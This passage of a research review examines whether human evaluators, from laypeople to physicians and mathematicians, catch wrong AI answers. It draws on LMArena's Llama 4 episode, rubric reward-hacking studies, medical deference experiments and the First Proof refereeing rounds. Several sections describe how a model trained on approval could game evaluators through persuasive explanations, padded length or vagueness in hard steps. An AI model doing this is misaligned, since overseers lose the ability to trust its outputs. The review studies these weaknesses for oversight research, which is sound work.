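An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena later said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the more than 2,000 matches that LMArena published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta's public version lacked this style, and AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

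The drop shows that a company can get a high rank by optimizing a version of its model for crowd approval, even if its ordinary model does not rank as high. It does not measure the effect of formatting alone, because the two versions probably differed in more than style. It also doesn't show that voters accepted more wrong answers, since nobody published a comparison of the two versions' correctness on those matches.

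### Scoring rubrics and expert labels

Experts can also influence training by writing rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. A single expert-written rubric can therefore affect the scores of thousands of answers. However, language models write many of the rubrics used in training.

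*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on machine-written rubrics for medicine and science. When a weak AI judge applied the medical rubrics, a growing share of the trained model's apparent progress was false. At first, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting, and by the end the panel rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

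The rubric was incomplete, so using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and little was for avoiding false statements. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) likewise found that some aspects of quality declined as the total score rose.

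Criteria written by experts can have the same weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on machine-written medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. The agreed criteria test things such as whether an urgent referral is clear. When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria for that case.

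Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so the difference lies in what the criteria require and how they are combined into a score. When points are simply added, an answer that omits the urgent advice can make up the lost points with several easy reminders, such as to drink enough water. The second score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, when the researchers gave credit only for meeting a whole group of related criteria and added conditions that cancel the credit.

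In that study, an AI model applied the physicians' criteria, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly treats a stronger AI judge's score as the best available estimate of true quality. These results show that reward diverged from a better measure of quality, but not whether doctors would notice.

No published study appears to compare a model trained on experts' judgments with one trained on novices' judgments of the same answers. The closest work compares rubrics made with more and less expert input. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models trained on purely machine-written rubrics did worse on HealthBench than those trained on rubrics made with expert guidance. Lyu and colleagues had physicians revise rubrics that a language model had drafted. A small model that scored 40.6 on HealthBench before training reached 46.9 when trained with the drafts and 51.0 with the revised rubrics. But on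 a separate test of medical safety and ethics, training with the drafts gave the higher score, 85.3 against 81.7.

The language model wrote the drafts knowing which answer most of the physicians preferred, so the drafts already contained expert input. The comparison therefore measures the value of the revisions, not of expert judgment as a whole. The physicians also had little time to look up doubtful claims. They spent 632 hours in total, a little over five minutes per question, and each rubric needed at least one review and an independent check.

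Lyu and colleagues credit the revisions with reducing reward hacking, but their main evidence is the HealthBench score, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that such a score can rise while the most important advice gets worse. Their training runs also typically ended within 20 steps, compared with 300 in the other study, so they would not have seen a later decline. A researcher could use their data to make the missing comparison by training one reward model on the original users' votes and another on the physicians' judgments, since the same 7,034 pairs have both.

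## Doctors and laypeople shown wrong AI explanations

Experiments in medicine come closer to testing whether expertise protects evaluators, because they give wrong AI advice to people with different amounts of medical knowledge. The largest, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), had 623 laypeople, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs with AI advice. Explanations of wrong diagnoses misled many laypeople but left the physicians' accuracy almost unchanged.

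*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), describes expertise as a firewall. The December 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures, and the article's main results for laypeople agree with them.

### How the skin experiment worked

Each layperson saw 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first had a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. An image-recognition model gave a diagnosis for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two.

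The physicians and students also saw 12 photographs, but their task was harder because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and the AI was right on about 79% of them.

Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the diagnosis, a few similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. A separate image model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and that diagnosis, and told it to explain the diagnosis in bullet points, listing only criteria it was certain of. When the image model was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation therefore supported the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge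 that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

The researchers also had some participants give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which made it possible to measure how much the advice changed their accuracy. The others saw the advice from the start.

### Laypeople followed right and wrong advice

Without AI, laypeople judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice added or took away.

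| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Diagnosis and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Diagnosis and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Diagnosis and language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so laypeople who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong gave the AI's answer. The 21.1-point fall in their accuracy therefore means that they gave the AI's wrong answer 21.1 points more often. Most of this increase occurred even without an explanation. Explanations added 6.5 points to the harm from wrong advice and 4.8 points to the benefit from right advice. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.032).

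Laypeople's overall accuracy still rose by 7.7 points with the explanations, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size, explained advice would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 61%.

Laypeople also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, laypeople still gained more from language-model explanations than from heat maps or similar photographs. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson who checked the photograph would have found this true, but harmless moles can be uneven too. Similarly, a reader in the 2024 experiment could find a real quotation that did not support the answer.

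### Why steady accuracy does not mean physicians rejected wrong advice

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points in any format, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But even without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. They saw only a photograph, whereas in practice they would also ask about symptoms and examine the patient. If they were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points.

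Physicians can also accept wrong advice without becoming less accurate. Suppose 100 physicians see a case of Lyme disease that the AI labels as pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. Eleven recognize Lyme disease and keep that diagnosis after seeing the advice, while the other 89 start with various wrong diagnoses. If 60 of those 89 switch to pityriasis rosea, accuracy is 11% both before and after the advice, but the false positive rate is 60%. The physicians' steady accuracy is therefore compatible with a false positive rate this high or one close to zero.

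The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. With AI, their first choice was correct 33% of the time, so they put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it was correct. They included the correct diagnosis somewhere among their three choices more often, about 60% of the time. Because they resisted correct advice too, their resistance to wrong advice is weaker evidence that they could tell it was wrong.

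Language-model explanations seem to have increased this reluctance. When physicians saw an explanation with the diagnosis rather than the diagnosis alone, they gained about 10 points less from right advice and did about 3 points better with wrong advice. Neither difference is statistically significant. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published study, also reports that clinicians did best with a diagnosis alone. If the pattern is real, it looks more like general caution than skill at recognizing bad explanations.

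Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they saw language-model explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). The explanations may have helped physicians recognize which of their diagnoses were doubtful, even though the diagnoses were no more accurate than with the other formats.

### Students and physicians on the same task

Laypeople and physicians did such different tasks that we can learn little about expertise by comparing their results. Medical students are a better comparison because they judged the same kinds of photographs as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs where the AI was also right. After adjustment for differences such as age and experience, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).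 Participants who rated their knowledge of skin disease more highly were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who rated it lower.

This is the study's best evidence that expertise reduces deference, though the difference is modest and could be very small. The students also followed the AI more than the physicians did when it was right, so they may have trusted it more in general.

The preprint does not show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI writes that it rose directly with experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were about 16 points less likely to be deferential. Those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

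### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician who sees the AI's answer before settling on a diagnosis may look mainly for signs that fit it, while one who has already settled on a diagnosis can compare the two. This order matters for research on RLHF because evaluators usually start from the model's answer and seldom write their own first.

Physicians who received language-model explanations were more often deferential when the advice came first, by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' defense against wrong AI advice. But the researchers divided the 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so 19 points is only three or four people. Adjusting for other differences between the physicians reduced the gap to 12.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.150). Among laypeople, seeing the advice first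 raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 points, which was also not significant.

Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis also made almost no difference to final accuracy in either group. People who started with the advice later reconsidered each photograph with it hidden, but their accuracy hardly changed. They may have become attached to the AI's answer or simply remembered it. Diagnosing first is a sensible precaution, but the experiment provides only weak evidence that it protects physicians.

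### Were less able people more deferential?

Xu and colleagues report that deferential people were less accurate even before seeing the AI's advice. At that stage, deferential laypeople judged 65.8% of photographs correctly, compared with 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the difference was about 19 points after adjustment. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

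Part of the link between low initial accuracy and deference comes from how deference was defined. Each layperson saw only two photographs with wrong advice and was labeled deferential if they got both wrong. Their first answers to those photographs also counted toward initial accuracy, so anyone who found both hard was likely to have a lower initial score and to be labeled deferential, whatever they thought of the AI.

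This effect could produce a gap in initial accuracy about as large as the one in the study even if all laypeople were equally able and equally deferential. As a simplified example, suppose each judges 70% of photographs correctly at first and abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one a quarter of the time. Accuracy on photographs where the AI is wrong would then fall by 17.5 points, close to the average in the experiment. By chance, about 23% of people would miss both photographs and count as deferential. Their initial accuracy would average 64.5%, compared with 71.6% for the others, a gap of about 7 points.

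The label is even less reliable for physicians. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two photographs with wrong advice 78% of the time, and so would usually be labeled deferential. The comparisons of order and of students with physicians use the same label, so they are weaker too. Less able people may really be more deferential, but a convincing test would measure ability on separate photographs and give each person wrong advice many more times.

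The finding on critical thinking is somewhat more secure. The physicians solved three short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10 pages, and the solver must work out how long 50 printers need for 50 pages. The obvious answer is 50 seconds, but the correct answer is 10. Deferential physicians scored lower on these puzzles (p = 0.028). The puzzles were separate from the photographs, so this link follows less directly from how deference was defined. Puzzle scores also did not significantly predict how often a physician's first choice was right, so high scorers probably did not just know more about skin disease. The habit of checking an obvious answer may help people question AI advice, but three puzzles and a crude measure of deference are not enough to establish this.

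### Able students can have more to lose

In a second experiment, described in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the ability of 257 medical students in China with a separate ten-question test, then gave them 15 cases in which they had to choose among five drugs. For each case the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half the students received the AI's reasoning as well as its recommendation. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had averaged 61.7% on the ten-question test.

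Compared with advice alone, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. These effects are similar in size to the 4.8 and 6.5 points that explanations added among laypeople in the skin experiment, although the tasks and measures differed. Persuasive explanations therefore made wrong advice more harmful even for people with some medical training.

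Khanna and colleagues describe the mechanism with a "persuasiveness weight":

ψ = e^(λq)

Here q is the quality of the explanation and λ is how strongly the reader responds to quality. If λ is zero, ψ is 1 and the explanation has no effect. If λ is positive, a better explanation makes the reader believe the recommendation more. The researchers assume that a language model explains right and wrong answers equally well, so a good explanation is not evidence that the recommendation is right.

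The students revised their beliefs as if explained advice were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. They were somewhat more skeptical of wrong advice, but still trusted it more than the AI's true accuracy of about 73% warranted. In a simplified case with two drugs, a student might correctly favor drug A with 70% confidence before the AI recommends drug B. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of B to 54% if the student treats the AI as 73% accurate, and to 62% if the student treats it as 79.2% accurate.

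Explanations of wrong advice still lowered accuracy when the AI showed its uncertainty. The drop was 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities for its top two drugs, compared with 3.1 points when the advice named only one drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the advice seem certain again despite the stated doubt.

Explanations most hurt the students who did well on the first test and were suitably unsure of their answers. They raised these students' accuracy by only 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Less able students who were overconfident benefited most, by 9.9 points. This seems to contradict the finding that weaker participants in the skin experiment were more deferential.

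But the two studies measured different things. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a right answer, and able students have more right answers to begin with. They could therefore lose more accuracy than weaker students even if they were no more gullible. To find out who is easier to persuade, researchers would need to compare how often each group adopts the AI's wrong answer, including when their first answer was also wrong.

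### A trial in which physicians did worse with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical resources. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

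Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

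These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The loss may therefore have been even larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

The Pakistani trial is strong evidence that physicians do better with right advice than with wrong advice, even after AI training. It is weaker evidence that wrong advice made them worse than they would have been alone, because no group worked without AI. Physicians in the flawed-advice group both lost a correct recommendation and received a misleading one, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The physicians in the skin experiment would also have looked vulnerable by the same comparison, because when they saw only the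 AI's diagnosis, right advice raised their accuracy by about 35 points more than wrong advice did.

The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot rule out that the twenty hours of instruction reduced the harm without removing it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 physicians who had AI training.

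### When explanations improved specialists' accuracy

Some explanations have helped specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

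Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the AI's explanations of its reasoning help physicians identify and correct its errors.

However, the prompts changed the diagnoses as well as the explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. When it listed possible diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases. For one patient, whose cancer had spread from her eye, the step-by-step answer correctly identified eye melanoma, but the list did not include melanoma. Some of the radiologists' improvement therefore probably came from more accurate diagnoses rather than better explanations.

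In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists used AI advice to judge possible melanomas, both with and without explanations modeled on dermatologists' own reasoning. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% with advice alone to 82.7% with explanations, but 20 of the dermatologists became less accurate.

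An overall improvement does not show that specialists resisted the AI's mistakes. In the skin experiment, laypeople also improved overall, and they gained the most from language-model explanations, even though these increased the harm from wrong advice more than any other format.

### Why the results differ

Task difficulty probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies of physicians. In the Pakistan study, physicians with good advice got the top diagnosis right nine times out of ten, so wrong advice could turn many right answers into wrong ones. In the skin experiment, physicians would have gotten very few diagnoses right even without wrong advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A study that uses accuracy to detect whether experts are misled needs cases that the experts can usually solve alone.

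The studies also differed in when physicians could see the advice. The finding that wrong advice did not lower physicians' accuracy comes from those who had entered their own diagnosis first. The physicians in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT at any time, including before forming an opinion. This difference may have contributed to the different results, though the skin experiment does not show that the order has a large effect.

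Explanations also vary in how much they give an expert to check. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that another model had made, so its text could not reveal where that model had gone wrong. Step-by-step reasoning from the model that makes the diagnosis might contain a mistake, such as a misread scan, that a radiologist could notice but a layperson probably could not. However, a language model's reasoning can also be fluent and wrong, as the drug experiment shows, and nobody has compared these two kinds of explanation with the same diagnoses and physicians.

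The remaining possibility, a plausible one, is that experience with similar cases helps people reject a persuasive but wrong explanation. Radiologists reading scans and dermatologists examining moles work in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians judged rashes they often could not identify. Medical students have studied the subject but have seen few patients. However, only the comparison between students and physicians tested the effect of experience on the same task, and it found a small difference on an unreliable measure.

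### Errors that nobody trained to pass a physician

None of these researchers trained an AI to win the approval of the people who judged its advice. The errors in the skin experiment came from an image model trained to recognize diseases, and GPT-4V wrote the explanations in a single attempt, without selection for persuasiveness. In the Pakistani trial, researchers inserted the errors by hand. The wrong answers in the drug and radiology experiments were ordinary mistakes by GPT-4o and GPT-4. Training on human feedback may have made these models' writing more convincing in general, but no study compared them with versions from before that training.

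The results therefore show how clinicians respond to errors that were not selected for being easy for them to miss. By the selection argument, physicians might accept far more of the errors made by a model trained on their approval.

The comparison of formats hints at what training could exploit. Adding a language-model explanation to a bare diagnosis made laypeople agree with the AI about 5 percentage points more often, although the diagnoses were equally accurate. A policy trained on these laypeople's approval could earn more reward by adding such explanations to both right and wrong answers. Physicians seem to have trusted the AI less when it gave these explanations, so a policy trained on their approval would probably gain nothing from this style. But training would search for other styles, and a model that learned to cite lab values or clinical guidelines might persuade a physician more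 than a layperson who does not know what they mean.

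## Programmers, mathematicians and scientists checking AI answers

A programmer can run an AI's code and a mathematician can check its proof step by step, whereas a physician looking at a photograph of a rash often can't settle whether the AI's diagnosis is right. Programmers and mathematicians should therefore be better placed to catch wrong answers, but only if they do the check, which can take far more work than producing the answer did.

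In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, mostly by reading them. They overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, partly because it was thorough and well written. They noticed obvious errors but often missed those they could have found only by running code or consulting documentation.

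The 52% error rate is out of date, because the models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on such questions than ChatGPT did in 2023. The share of errors that participants missed, 39%, may not have fallen, since the remaining errors are probably less obvious.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

The best recent evidence comes from mathematics. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones, without their proofs. They had already proved all ten, and they gave anyone with an AI system about a week to do the same. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the project, describes this round as a preliminary experiment and not a benchmark. Nobody formally graded the submissions.

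Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that publicly available models wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct. OpenAI believed that six of the ten proofs from its newest internal models were probably correct. Several submissions looked credible, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the organizers released their own proofs on February 14. A proper check was going to take days. A later article, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports five apparent successes for OpenAI and six for Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, though experts still disagreed about one of Aletheia's six.

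The timing suggests that having a correct proof for comparison made the errors easier to find. RLHF evaluators seldom have one.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not part of the project, complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to Scientific American, a model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A reader has to know the cited result or look it up to find the first error, and has to redo the calculation to find the second.

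A proof's length alone can therefore keep a referee from finding an error. Suppose a referee has time to check six pages closely, and a proof's one error is equally likely to be on any page. The referee will miss it half the time in a 12-page proof and three-quarters of the time in a 24-page proof. A model trained on this referee's approval could raise its reward by writing longer proofs, without getting better at mathematics. Real experts do better than this because they look hardest at the steps where they expect difficulty.

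### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The second round, in June 2026, had formal grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that four AI systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 submissions of up to 12 pages each. A technical fault prevented the fortieth. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to referee the submissions. Two or three of them judged each submission without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict for each submission.

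| Verdict | What it means | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Any errors are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The editors told referees that a comprehensible and correct proof must receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. This rule made it harder to confuse presentation with correctness. One proof in topology passed even though the referees found it far too long and it never defined a word it used throughout. Another, about matroids (structures that generalize independence), was mostly readable, but the referees rejected it because its most important step was a vague paragraph.

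That paragraph fits a wider pattern in which the AI systems tended to handle routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organizers, described this unusual "texture" in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* and said that citations were abundant for routine steps. A reader who takes detail and citations as signs of care would be reassured by the parts that least need checking. A specialist often knows beforehand which step is hard and can check it first.

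Specialists also know the literature. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and credited it to a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. On a problem about random processes, the same model cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows for negligible exceptions. All three referees rejected this proof too, though Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. In another case, the referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma that the submission had credited to the literature.

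The referees caught these failures under favorable conditions. They compared the submissions with the problem-setter's own proof, and one referee was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem being judged. Some of the failures were also easy to spot. At least five of the 22 failed submissions included an admission that they were incomplete, and at least two more were attempted proofs of a false statement, which a reader who knew the right answer could reject without checking the steps. But the referees did more than match each proof against the official one, since they rated one proof essentially flawless even though it used a new approach to the problem about random processes.

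None of the four systems had been trained on these referees' approval. A model trained on their verdicts might learn to be vague in the parts of an answer that they tend not to check.

### Did the referees find the same errors?

Abouzaid and colleagues describe few disagreements in their summaries of the referees' reports, though they give no overall rate of agreement. One referee called a proof essentially flawless while another asked for minor revisions, and the referees of a different proof debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it. The summaries mention no proof that one referee passed and another failed. The referees worked at the same meeting and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their judgments may not have been fully independent.

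The proof they debated relied on a "fact" from the literature that its two cited sources did not establish. One proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. After much thought, the referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Testing the claim on examples would probably not have exposed the gap, because a true claim has no counterexamples. To find it, a reader had to check the sources or try to prove the claim.

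Agreement among the referees also doesn't measure how many errors they all missed. Their verdicts were the standard of correctness, so an error that nobody noticed would count as correct. The second round therefore doesn't provide a false positive rate for experts.

A later analysis, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring what individual referees overlook. It turned the referees' reports into a list of known errors for testing automated checkers. It excluded one system whose proofs had many errors each and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. The share of flawed proofs is high because this selection dropped proofs that needed only minor revisions. The selection also removed disagreements, so the 16 proofs can't show how common those were.

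The 13 flawed proofs had 24 distinct errors between them, or nearly two each. GPT-5.5 compiled the list from the reports and recorded which referees had raised each error. Such a record makes it possible to estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that referee A finds 12 errors, referee B finds 10, and 6 are the same. B found half of A's errors, so B probably found about half of all the errors, which would make 20 in total:

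estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two referees found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that each error is equally easy to find and that the referees work independently. If both tend to miss the same errors, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. It can also be too high, because a referee who finds a fatal gap may stop looking and so not list errors that another referee reports. For the same reason, the list of 24 may be incomplete, although Barkallah and colleagues treat it as complete when they score their checkers.

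### Checking costs more than writing

Thirty referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of expert labor, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 submissions. At eight hours a day and the $50 an hour assumed earlier, that is roughly $600 per submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten submissions for $117, or about $12 each, so checking one cost around 50 times as much as writing it. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

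Easier mathematics takes less time to check. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training graded more than 1,300 proofs that AI models, mostly from 2025, had written for university-level problems. The graders worked in their own areas. Where possible, two graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Grading took over 1,000 hours in total, or about 45 minutes per proof, compared with about 12 hours per submission in the second round of First Proof.

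By the third round, in October 2026, AI systems had become both better and cheaper. According to First Proof's press release (2026), ProofCouncil, a program that calls several AI models and checks their work, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, for $36. Thirty reviewers again met for two days. They had 45 submissions to judge, so each submission took about 1.3 days of expert time, or more than $500 at the same assumed wage, while GPT-6 Astra's submissions cost less than $4 each to write. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, cautions against pooling the two rounds' results because both the problems and the scoring changed.

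The new scoring accounted for the burden of wrong proofs. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing received zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld answers to five problems and got three of the other five right.

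In a simplified version, a proof earns 1 if the referees accept it and −1 if they reject it. If they judge perfectly, submitting a proof pays only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If they accept all right proofs but also a share m of wrong ones, submitting pays whenever

chance of being right > (1 − 2m) / (2 − 2m)

With m = 0.3, the threshold falls to about 29%. So penalties discourage bluffing less when evaluators are easier to fool, which is also when bluffing does the most harm.

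In First Proof's third round, reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but only four had adequate citations, so a reader who rejected every proof with inadequate citations would have rejected at least three correct ones.

Refereeing on this scale is hard to sustain. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs, leaving about 216 without them. At the pace of the October reviewers, one expert would need roughly 290 working days to referee those 216, and longer if the proofs exceed 12 pages. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

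### An objection to a correct proof

Experts can also reject correct answers. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a computer-checked proof. The First Proof referees had lacked a standard of correctness that didn't depend on human judgment, and these proofs provided one. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 human assessments of the written arguments and found no confirmed error in a main result.

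One early assessment, in which the two reviewers took part, claimed to find an error in a proof about games that players repeat many times in parallel. One step of the proof required that the average probability of failure be above a certain threshold. The proof marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The altered condition looked reversed and even had a counterexample. The two reviewers withdrew the objection after they inspected the typeset manuscript.

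They had tested a step of the argument, as a careful referee should, instead of trusting how it read, but that step was not in the proof. Working through an argument protects experts from being misled only if they start from the original proof.

Two assessments of another chapter found no errors, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major revisions, because it found several analytic steps too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as "verification incomplete", a category that RLHF judgments usually lack. An evaluator who can only choose "correct" or "wrong" has to give an uncheckable step one of those labels. Approving such steps lets a policy earn reward by compressing whatever it can't prove. Rejecting them will sometimes penalize correct work, but it encourages the policy to write out its arguments in full.

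### Scientists questioning a system about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys et al., 2026) reports a study in which scientists judged a system's answers about papers they had written, a subject few evaluators could know better. Three experts with 15 to 40 years of research experience first helped to sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 types. Ten other scientists and engineers then questioned the system about their own papers and judged its answers with and without the list of error types.

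Subject knowledge helped evaluators notice omissions and errors in the order of events. One answer, about how engineers had tested an array of microphones, left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. A developer of language models noted only that the answer lacked detail and was missing crucial information, while the subject expert also recognized that it misrepresented the sequence of tests.

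Without the list, the ten scientists noticed errors and omissions. With it, they appeared to notice problems they had missed, particularly citation errors and subtle fabrications. They may have missed false citations for true claims because an author who already knows a claim is true has little need to check its source. If so, more subject knowledge would not solve the problem and might make it worse. The First Proof referees did catch many bad citations, but they had instructions to comment on citations, and a false citation in a proof can leave the conclusion unsupported.

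Martin-Boyle and colleagues are cautious about the list's benefit, and their study was small and qualitative. The study suggests that a reminder to check for a particular kind of error may help even experts.

### Research ideas before and after researchers tried them

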